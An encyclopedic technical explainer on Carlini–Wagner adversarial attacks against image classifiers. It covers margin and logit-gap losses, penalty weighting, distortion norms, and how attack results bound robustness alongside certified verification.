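# Carlini–Wagner attacks: finding adversarial examples with a relaxed margin loss, and their use as a baseline for certified robustness

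## Classifiers, small perturbations, attacks and certificates

A Carlini–Wagner attack finds a very small change to an input, usually an image, that makes a neural network misclassify it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three versions of the attack and suggested that designers of a new defence should at least check whether it resists them. The attack uses gradient descent, and its result is the distance between the original image and the altered one. Researchers use this distance as a measure of the network's robustness and compare it with certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change below a given size can alter the label.

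### Logits and the margin

An image classifier is a function whose input x is a list of pixel intensities, usually scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three. The network turns this list into one score per class, and these scores are the logits, Z(x). The classifier's label C(x) is the class with the largest logit.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. It keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class.

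Suppose that a network knows three classes (cat, dog and frog) and that a photograph of a cat produces the logits 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and the cross-entropy is about 0.23. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest of the others. Writing y for the true class,

$$M(x) = Z(x)_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x)_i .$$

For the cat, the margin is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5, and the frog's logit isn't used. A positive margin means the classifier is right, and a margin of zero means a tie, which puts the input on the decision boundary. If someone alters the photograph so that the logits become 2.9, 3.1 and 0.6, the margin falls to −0.2 and the classifier labels it "dog".

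Cross-entropy depends on the same differences between logits. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it as

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y}\Big),$$

which for the cat is log(1 + e^(−1.5) + e^(−3.5)), again about 0.23. Here the frog does count, though only a little.

Most experiments in this field use one of three image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits from 0 to 9 in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is represented by 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. The version of ImageNet that these experiments use has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

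### Adversarial examples and the attacker

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that a classifier labels wrongly, even though it lies close to an input x that the classifier labels correctly. The difference δ is called the perturbation. The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), which also showed that such perturbations have little in common with ordinary noise. One of the paper's MNIST networks, with two hidden layers, made no errors on its training images. Perturbations computed separately for each image, with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Random Gaussian noise about five times as large (a standard deviation of 0.3) caused errors on only 5% of them. A network can therefore classify most noisy images correctly even when every image has an adversarial example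 very close to it, in a direction that random sampling almost never hits.

A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, such as "frog" for a cat, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) prefer "error-specific" and "error-generic", because earlier security research used "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users. An attacker can build an untargeted attack from targeted ones by aiming at every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. Carlini and Wagner regard a direct untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for this procedure.

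In a white-box attack such as Carlini–Wagner, the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how each logit would respond to a slight change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and look at outputs. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, justifies assuming white-box access in its taxonomy of attacks as a way to test a system against the worst-case adversary, and Biggio and Roli give the same reason.

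### Measuring the size of a change

Distortion measures how close a perturbed image is to the original. It is the size of the perturbation in a stated norm, and four norms are in common use. Changing the four-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) gives the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

- L0 counts the pixels that changed: 2.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
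- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest single change: 0.4.

If all four pixels shift by 0.25 instead, the L2 distortion is still 0.5, but L0 rises to 4, L1 rises to 1.0 and L-infinity falls to 0.25. A distortion value is therefore meaningful only if the norm is known, and each norm permits a different kind of change. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of x under a stated norm.

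Distortion figures also depend on the scale used for pixel values. Image files store intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so papers often give L-infinity distortions as fractions such as 2/255 (about 0.008) or 8/255 (about 0.031). Szegedy and colleagues reported a root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of pixels gives the L2 distance. For MNIST the factor is 28, so their 0.058 corresponds to an L2 distortion of about 1.6.

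### Two forms of the attacker's problem

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The last condition, where n is the number of intensities in the image, keeps the result a valid image. The minimum distortion of x, written Δ(x), is the size of the best possible solution. The targeted Carlini–Wagner attack addresses this form of the problem but replaces the condition on the label with a weighted penalty.

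In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker receives a radius ε and looks for any success inside the norm ball:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

where L is a loss, such as cross-entropy, that grows as the classifier does worse on the true class. The same limits on pixel intensities apply.

Both forms date from 2013, when, according to NIST, two groups independently proposed attacking classifiers by gradient-based optimisation. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper reposted in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) minimised a malware detector's score within a maximum distance of the original file. Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem for deep image classifiers. Attacks on simpler systems are older, and Biggio and Roli trace work on fooling linear spam filters back to 2004.

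Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that starts at a random point in an L-infinity ball of radius ε around the original image. Each iteration moves every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, then projects the result back into the ball by clipping any pixel more than ε from its original value. The attack runs until the loss levels off and can restart from other random points. When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the final losses were very close together. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

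If an attacker could solve the fixed-budget problem exactly, the smallest ε that allowed a success would be the minimum distortion, and the fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems would give the same information. Real attacks solve neither problem exactly. For each image, a fixed-budget run shows whether the attack succeeded at one radius, while a minimum-norm run gives a distance.

These distances give the robust accuracy at any radius, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a classifier mislabels one of five test images before any attack, and the attack finds distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 for the other four. Robust accuracy is then 80% at radius 0 and 40% at radius 0.5. The choice of radius can change which of two models looks better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied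 the radius ε away from the benchmark's usual value and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in an L2 ranking.

### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Carlini and Wagner write that one can evaluate a network's robustness by trying to prove a lower bound or by constructing attacks that demonstrate an upper bound. They add that proofs are much harder to carry out in practice, and that an upper bound from a weak attack may not be useful. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply both bounds to the minimum distortion of an individual input.

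Return to the cat, and suppose that an attack produces an image at L2 distance 0.9 that the network labels "dog". Then Δ(x) is at most 0.9. Nobody has to trust the attack for this, since anyone can run the network on the altered image and measure the distance. Suppose also that a certificate of radius 0.5 exists, a proof that no perturbation with an L2 size of up to 0.5 changes the label. Then Δ(x) is at least 0.5. In general,

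$$r_{\text{certificate}} \;\le\; \Delta(x) \;\le\; d_{\text{attack}},$$

provided that both numbers refer to the same network, the same input and the same norm. (For a targeted attack the right-hand inequality still holds, because an image that has become a frog is misclassified whatever the attacker's purpose was.) The certificate covers every point of the ball, so it makes no difference how much the attacker knows or which algorithm the attacker uses.

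An attack that finds no adversarial example gives no bound on robustness, because it has tried only a limited number of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and an adversarial example may lie elsewhere in the ball. Carlini and Wagner's case study was defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped nearly all earlier attacks but failed against theirs on every image. Scionis and colleagues point out that high robust accuracy on a benchmark may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack, and that a reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

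A network is robust in a norm ball around x exactly when its margin M is positive at every point of the ball, so robustness depends on the smallest value of M there. An attacker evaluates M at particular points, so the lowest value it finds is never below the true minimum. A single point with a negative margin proves that the network is not robust, but a lowest observed margin of 0.3 leaves the question open. A prover calculates a lower bound on M over the whole ball. One simple method, which Weng and colleagues describe, divides the margin at x by the fastest rate at which it can fall. If the cat's margin of 1.5 can fall by at most 3 per unit of L2 distance, it stays positive at every distance below 0.5.

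Proofs can fail too, and a failed proof is not evidence that an adversarial example exists. If the prover's bound guarantees only that M stays above −0.1, the true minimum may still be positive because the bound may be loose. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves robustness in the ball or returns a counterexample, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

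The same reasoning also applies to a whole test set. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) defines certified accuracy at a given radius as the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate of at least that radius. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) treats certified accuracy as a lower bound on worst-case accuracy and robust accuracy under attack as an upper bound.

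Melis and colleagues report both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. They used AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and a complete verifier with a time limit. One network, which they had trained to be easy to verify, labelled 79.21% of the unaltered images correctly and 68.39% correctly under attack. The verifier certified 65.08%. Out of every hundred images, the network therefore mislabelled about 21 without any attack, the attacks caused it to mislabel another 11, the verifier certified 65, and about 3 remained undecided.

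Their second network was trained on adversarial examples, but not to make its robustness easier to prove. Its accuracy under attack was higher, at 72.41%, but its certified accuracy was approximately zero. The certified figure comes from only ten images, and the verifier neither proved robustness nor found a counterexample for any of them within 1,000 seconds. The network may therefore well be robust on most of the images that survived the attacks. Together, the two figures show only that its true robust accuracy at this radius is at most 72.41%.

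## Replacing the misclassification constraint with a weighted penalty

Carlini and Wagner start from the targeted form of the minimum-norm problem, which requires one chosen wrong label t:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The pixel limits are easy to enforce, for instance by clipping any intensity that leaves the range, but the label condition is much harder. As δ changes, the label stays "cat" over a whole region and then jumps to "frog", so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no direction to follow. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) follows Carlini and Wagner in replacing the label with an inequality between logits. Logits vary continuously, so an optimiser can use them to measure whether a small change in δ has moved the image closer to being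 misclassified.

The inequality is still hard to enforce. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the difficulty of the minimum-norm problem to this constraint, because the logits are a highly nonlinear function of the pixels. PGD can project an image back into an L2 or L-infinity ball with a line or two of arithmetic, but there is no such simple projection for a constraint on the network's prediction, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*.

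### From a constraint to a weighted sum

A penalty method drops the difficult constraint and adds a term to the objective that grows with the violation. Szegedy and colleagues minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n ,$$

where the loss is the cross-entropy for the target label. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and handles the pixel limits itself, and they repeated the minimisation for different values of c. Here c multiplies the distance, so a large c keeps the perturbation small and a small c favours the target label. The closest adversarial example should therefore come from the largest c that still produces the label t. (The paper describes a search for the minimum c, which looks like a slip.)

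Carlini and Wagner put the weight on the other term:

$$\min_{\delta} \; D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

D is the distance, and f is at most zero exactly when the attack succeeds. Dividing Szegedy's objective by its c gives the same form, so c = 0.1 in Szegedy's objective corresponds to c = 10 in this one. From here on, c multiplies the loss.

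Of the seven candidates for f that Carlini and Wagner compared, they adopted the gap between the largest other logit and the target's logit, cut off at zero:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big).$$

When the true class has the highest logit and the target the second highest, the gap equals the margin M. The loss falls in proportion to the gap and then stays at zero, a shape called a hinge.

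### A linear example

Take a classifier with two classes whose logits are linear functions of the pixels, and ignore the pixel limits. An image has a margin of 3, and the difference w between the two classes' weight vectors has length 2. Then M(x + δ) = 3 + w·δ. A move of length d directly against w lowers the margin by 2d, and a move of the same length in any other direction lowers it by less. The lowest margin within reach at distance d is therefore 3 − 2d. It hits zero at d = 1.5, which is the minimum distortion. (At exactly 1.5 the classes tie, so a real attack has to go very slightly further.)

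Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack uses the squared distance. In this example it minimises

$$J(d) = d^2 + c \cdot \max(3 - 2d,\, 0).$$

Before the boundary, the slope of J is 2d − 2c, which is zero at d = c. With c = 1, the minimum is at distance 1, where J is 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 2.25 at the boundary. The image there has a margin of 1 and is still classified correctly, so the attack has failed and the distance of 1 gives no upper bound. With c at 1.5 or more, J falls until the boundary and rises after it, so the minimum is at distance 1.5.

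If the attack used the distance d instead of its square, the slope before the boundary would be 1 − 2c. It would then be best to stay at the original image when c is below 0.5 and to go straight to 1.5 when c is above it. Carlini and Wagner give the general rule that the attack takes a first step only if c is larger than the inverse of the gradient of f, here 1/2. The squared distance has no such threshold because its gradient is zero at the original image, but an attack that uses it can stop too early.

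Raising c to 10 leaves the optimum at 1.5 in both versions but makes it harder to reach. The gradient of the loss term is now 20, while the gradient of the squared distance is at most 3 before the boundary. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 therefore jumps from 0 to 2 in its first step. Beyond the boundary the hinge is zero, so only the distance term acts, and it brings d back to 1.6 and then to 1.28. At 1.28 the input is correctly classified again, so the loss term pushes d to about 3.02 in the next step. With c = 2, the same procedure approaches the boundary gradually and then moves back and forth between about 1.2 and 1.6.

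*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this behaviour on a two-dimensional classifier. With a low weight, the attack can fail. A higher weight can bring it to the closest adversarial point but makes its path oscillate across the boundary. The illustration omits Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner use, so it shows the mechanism but not the size of the effect in the real attack.

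In the linear example, a step that overshoots the boundary still lies on the line from the original image to the nearest boundary point. Real decision boundaries are curved, so the direction in which the loss falls fastest at the original image may not lead to the nearest point. When c is large, the early steps follow that direction, and the distance term has almost no effect on them. Carlini and Wagner call such steps "overly-greedy" and blame them for suboptimal results.

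### When a finite weight is enough

Carlini and Wagner state that the constrained and penalised problems are equivalent, in that their optimal solutions match for some c > 0. For the hinge, this is close to a standard optimisation theorem about penalties that grow in proportion to the constraint violation. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, calls a penalty exact if a single minimisation, at a suitable finite weight, can give the exact solution of the constrained problem. By this theorem, under the usual first-order conditions, a strict local solution of the constrained problem is also a local minimum of the penalised one whenever the weight exceeds the Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which slightly loosening the constraint would lower the optimal objective value.

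For the squared L2 distance, and with no pixel at its limit, the multiplier at the nearest boundary point is

$$c^{*} = \frac{2\,d^{*}}{s},$$

where d* is the smallest distance at which the attack can succeed and s is the length of the gradient of the logit gap at that point. The linear example has d* = 1.5 and s = 2, which gives the threshold of 1.5 found above. For the unsquared distance the multiplier is 1/s, or 0.5.

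The corner in the hinge is essential for the penalty to be exact. The textbook chapter shows that a smooth penalty on violations cannot be exact in general, because it becomes flat where the violation vanishes, while the distance term still has a slope there. If the linear example used the square of the hinge, the minimum would be at 1.2 for c = 1, about 1.46 for c = 10 and about 1.496 for c = 100, and it would not reach 1.5 for any finite c.

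A hinge has the same problem if the margin itself becomes flat at the boundary. Suppose the margin along the best path were (1.5 − d)³ instead of 3 − 2d, so that it still changed sign at 1.5 but with a slope of zero. The penalised minimum would then be at about 1.40 for c = 100 and about 1.49 for c = 10,000, and it would stay on the correctly classified side for every finite c. Burke's *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (1991) gives the exact condition, called calmness. A finite weight works at a solution if and only if loosening the constraint by a small amount u lowers the objective near that solution by at most a fixed multiple of u. In the linear example, accepting a leftover margin of u shortens the distance by u/2. In the cubic one, accepting 0.001 shortens it by 0.1 and accepting 0.000001 shortens it by 0.01, so the reduction per unit of u grows without limit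 as u shrinks.

The networks that Carlini and Wagner attacked consist mainly of linear operations and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Their margins are therefore piecewise linear and cannot flatten gradually as the cubic does. Whenever such a network has an adversarial example, a finite weight exists, although it can be very large if the margin slopes very gently near the boundary.

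Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so Szegedy's version still penalises examples that are already misclassified. It is a Lagrangian, a fixed weighted sum of the objective and the constraint function. Szegedy and colleagues note that their method would be exact for a convex (bowl-shaped) loss but is only approximate for neural networks. Even with a convex loss, the weight c has to be right. In the linear example with squared distance, cross-entropy puts the minimum at 1.5 only if c is exactly 3. At c = 10 the minimum is at about 2.15, 43% too far, whereas the hinge still gives 1.5.

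In a non-convex problem, there may be no weight that gives the constrained solution. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning, prove this with a one-variable problem: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. The weighted sum cos x + c sin x has its minimum at π/2 when c is below 1, which violates the constraint, and at 0 when c is above 1, which satisfies the constraint by more than necessary and gives a higher value of cos x. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no value of c gives π/6. In general, minimising a fixed weighted sum can reach only those trade-offs between objective and constraint that lie on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, so it misses solutions where the curve lies above that envelope.

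Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalties on violations from this criticism, and their example shows why. If max(sin x − 0.5, 0) replaces sin x, π/6 becomes the best point once the weight c exceeds about 1.73. The Lagrange multiplier there is only about 0.58. For weights between these two values, π/6 is a local minimum, but π/2, which violates the constraint, gives a lower penalized objective. This is consistent with the textbook theorem, which guarantees only a local minimum.

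The same thing can happen to an image. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at L2 distance 1.5, but the margin drops to 0.01 at a point 0.5 away. The squared distance to the nearer point is smaller by 2.25 − 0.25 = 2, so c has to exceed 200 before the adversarial example has the lower objective. Carlini and Wagner's claim therefore holds for their hinge if the margin falls at a non-zero rate at the boundary, but the weight it requires may be impractically large. The claim doesn't hold in general for candidates that continue below zero, as four of their seven do.

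Exactness also concerns only the location of the minimum, which gradient descent may never reach. The textbook chapter proves that a point which remains stationary for every sufficiently large weight either satisfies the first-order conditions of the constrained problem or is an "infeasible stationary point", where the constraint is violated and no small move reduces the violation to first order. In an attack, this would be a correctly classified image for which no small change reduces the margin to first order. Liang and colleagues likewise caution that penalty methods do not guarantee a feasible solution, which here means a successful adversarial example.

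### Sensitivity to the weight on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of c matters for their logit-gap loss on MNIST, using values from 0.01 to 100 spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Below 0.1, the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1, it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples were further from the originals. Once c is high enough, increasing it doesn't move the optimum of a hinge penalty, so the extra distance is probably due to gradient descent failing to reach that optimum.

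Carlini and Wagner concluded that the best choice is often the smallest c at which the attack succeeds, because descent then reduces the distance and the loss together instead of one before the other. The resulting distance was within 5% of the optimum in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. "Optimum" here means the distance the same attack finds with the best value of c, so the percentages measure how much the rule for choosing c increases the distance. The true minimum distortion could be lower than either result.

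The smallest working c differs between images, and the formula c* = 2d*/s explains much of the variation. If two images have slope s = 2 and smallest successful distances d* of 0.3 and 3, their thresholds c* are also 0.3 and 3. A fixed weight of 1 is more than three times the first threshold and fails on the second image. A low fixed weight therefore tends to fail on the images that are hardest to attack, while a high one avoids most of these failures but gives longer distances. Nobody can calculate the right value in advance because it depends on d*, the distance the attack is meant to find.

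The right weight also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 does not change any label or distance, but it makes s ten times larger and c* ten times smaller. A weight that works for one network may therefore be useless for another.

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues recorded the best weight that the Carlini–Wagner attack found for each of several MNIST images. The weights ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a factor of more than 65,000. Networks trained on adversarial examples often required higher weights, as one would expect if their decision boundaries are further away or their margins fall more slowly. Many of the possible values in this range are far below 0.1, where Carlini and Wagner rarely saw the attack succeed. The two groups trained their networks separately, and a difference in logit scale could explain some of the discrepancy.

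Carlini and Wagner therefore choose the weight c separately for each image with a modified binary search, rerunning the whole descent for each value they try. In 2020, Rony, Granger and colleagues proposed a method that instead adjusts the weight during a single run.

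## The margin loss and why it uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for f, some based on softmax probabilities and others on logits, and chose the logit gap g, which is the largest non-target logit minus the target's logit. Each candidate was supposed to be at most zero exactly when the attack succeeds. Below, p is the target's probability and q is the largest probability among the other classes.

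### Seven candidates on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner tested every candidate on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each instance, the attack tried 20 values of the weight c in a binary search and ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each value. The table gives the formulas as the paper prints them, the average L2 distance and success rate for a randomly chosen target label, and the success rate for the hardest target to reach. All runs used a change of variables that keeps every pixel within its limits.

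| Loss | Formula as printed | Average distance | Success | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | 1 + log p | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| f2, probability gap | max(q − p, 0) | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| f3, smoothed probability gap | log(1 + e^(q − p)) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| f4, shortfall from one half | max(0.5 − p, 0) | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| f5 | −log(2p − 2) | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
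| f6, logit gap | max(g, 0) | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| f7, smoothed logit gap | log(1 + e^g) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The probability gap f2 succeeded in only 44% of attacks. Its average distance of 3.22 is shorter than that of the logit gap f6, but it covers only the successful attacks, which were probably the easier ones. When the attack instead clipped the pixels after each step, f2 succeeded 74% of the time, but at an average distance of 15.06, compared with 3.41 for f6. Among the losses that always succeeded, cross-entropy gave the longest distances, about 25% longer than f6's.

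Two of the formulas can't be right as printed. The expression for f1 is at most zero when p is below about 0.37, so minimising it would drive the target's probability towards zero. Its sign is evidently reversed. In f5, 2p − 2 is never positive, because p cannot exceed 1, so it has no real logarithm. The intended formula may have been −log(2p), which is at most zero when p is at least one half. Like the condition for f4, this guarantees the target label but isn't necessary, since a class can win with a probability of 0.4 if two others have 0.3 each.

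Reversing the sign of f1 gives cross-entropy minus 1, and −log(2p) is cross-entropy minus log 2. These corrected losses would have identical gradients and should produce nearly identical attacks, but the paper reports distances of 4.35 and 3.58, so the code must have computed something other than the corrected formula for at least one of them. This doesn't affect the comparison between the logit gap and the probability gap, because f2 and f6 satisfy the paper's condition as printed.

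### Saturated probabilities and nearly linear logits

Carlini and Wagner explain the results by following a straight line from the original image to an adversarial example. On the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target's logit changed almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns this steady rise into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability hardly changes near the original image, rises steeply around the decision boundary and then levels off.

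With only two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^g), and the slope of p with respect to the gap has size p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at the boundary, where g = 0, but only about 0.0000008 at g = 14. If c is 1, the loss f4 therefore has so little effect at the original image that even a minute distance penalty keeps the image in place. Raising c to a million increases the initial slope of the weighted loss to about 0.8 per unit of the gap, but that slope grows to 250,000 at the boundary and far exceeds the slope of the distance term, so no constant c can balance the two terms along the whole path.

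Carlini and Wagner measured an effect of this size, with an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. When they searched for a weight c between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰, the average c for f4 was 10⁶. The slope of the logit gap, by contrast, stays roughly constant along the path, so the same weight suits both the first and last steps.

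This explanation fits f2, f3 and f4. The paper also applies it to cross-entropy and attributes the figure of 2⁻²⁰ to f1, but the mathematics of cross-entropy doesn't support that. With two classes, −log p equals log(1 + e^g), whose slope is 1 − p. The slope is close to 1 at the original image and 0.5 at the boundary, so it changes only by a factor of two, because the logarithm undoes the flattening. Two-class cross-entropy is also f7 plus a constant, and f7 performed almost as well as f6. If the code for f1 had instead used a loss proportional to p, the tiny gradient would make sense, but then f1 should have failed about as often as f4, and it succeeded every time. The MNIST test is good evidence against losses based on raw probabilities, but weaker evidence against targeted cross-entropy.

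### The final loss and the confidence κ

The published attack adds one parameter to f6, the confidence κ (kappa):

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's default, the loss stops falling once the target's logit equals the largest other logit. With a positive κ, it keeps falling until the target's logit is larger by κ, which makes the target's probability e^κ times that of the runner-up. In the linear example with margin 3 − 2d, the solution is at distance 1.5 for κ = 0 and at distance 2 for κ = 1. A positive κ therefore gives a looser upper bound on the minimum distortion, and it is mainly used to produce examples that also fool other networks. Because κ is a difference between logits, its effect depends on their scale. If a network's logits are ten times larger, κ = 1 is only a tenth as large relative to the other logit differences.

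The untargeted version replaces the gap with the margin:

$$f(x') = \max\big(M(x'),\, -\kappa\big).$$

Until the cut-off, its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients,

$$\nabla M(x') = \nabla Z(x')_y - \nabla Z(x')_j ,$$

where j is the wrong class that currently has the largest logit. A descent step therefore lowers the true class's logit relative to that of class j. For the targeted loss, the corresponding gradient is that of the strongest non-target logit minus that of the target's logit. After the cut-off, both gradients are zero.

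These gradients contain no probabilities, although one can also write the margin in terms of them. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their softmax probabilities, because the shared denominator cancels. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that the untargeted margin loss is therefore the sum of two cross-entropy terms, one that lowers the true class's probability and one that raises the runner-up's.

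### The margin in fixed-budget attacks

A fixed-budget attack has no distance term and needs no weight c. To use the margin in PGD under the L-infinity norm, an attacker repeats the step

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla M(x_k))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π projects the image back into the norm ball of radius ε. Many papers call this attack "CW" or "PGD-CW", although it has only the loss in common with Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm method and returns no minimised distance.

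The sign of the margin determines whether an attack succeeds, while cross-entropy has no such threshold. Suppose an attack can reach two points, where the probabilities of the true class and two wrong classes are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at the first, and 0.45, 0.55 and 0 at the second. The cross-entropy is 0.92 at the first point and 0.80 at the second. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore selects the first point, where the label is still correct, while an attack on the margin selects the second, which is misclassified. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a linear three-class classifier with this problem. For that classifier and a radius of 0.8, maximising cross-entropy exactly leaves the label unchanged, while optimising the margin exactly finds an adversarial example.

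Cross-entropy can also fail for numerical reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient for the true class as

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla Z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla Z_i ,$$

where p_i is the softmax probability of class i. When the network is nearly certain of the true class, 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

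A network can produce this certainty just by having large logits. For the cat photograph with logits 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, 1 − p_y is about 0.2. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the predicted label for any input, but it reduces 1 − p_y to about 0.0000003. Multiplying the original logits by a hundred reduces it to about 10⁻⁶⁵, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. PGD under L-infinity uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient still produces a full step, but an entry of exactly zero leaves its pixel unchanged.

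Croce and Hein found this behaviour in a published CIFAR-10 defence that labelled 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and a strong version of PGD with this loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%. Their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD alone gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied another network's logits by factors from 10⁻³ to 10³, and its accuracy under PGD also changed considerably. They replaced the logits with the cosines of the angles between the network's last internal features and each class's weights, because these cosines don't change when the logits are scaled up.

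*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports a cross-entropy attack at an L-infinity radius of 255/255, which allows every pixel to take any value. One network kept some of its accuracy even after extensive tuning. With no real limit on the perturbation, this shows that the optimisation failed, not that the network was robust. The researchers then switched to a loss they call a modified DLR, which is the negative of the margin.

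The margin's gradient grows with the logits instead of vanishing. This doesn't affect PGD under L-infinity, because the gradient's signs stay the same. Croce and Hein caution that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient in principle. For instance, dividing the logits by 10⁵⁰ would make the margin's gradient round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

### The Difference of Logits Ratio and AutoAttack

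Croce and Hein removed the dependence on scale by dividing the margin by another difference between logits. Their Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), which the attacker maximises, is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{M(x)}{a - b} ,$$

where a is the largest logit and b the third-largest. For the cat, DLR is −1.5/3.5, or about −0.43. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −15/35, which is the same. For the altered photograph with logits 2.9, 3.1 and 0.6, which the network labels "dog", DLR is 0.2/2.5 = 0.08. For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0. As *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) shows, its sign separates correct predictions from errors just as the margin's does.

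The attack can also raise DLR by making the denominator larger, without getting closer to success. If the frog's logit drops from 0.5 to −3.0 while the others stay the same, DLR rises from −0.43 to −0.21, although the margin is still 1.5.

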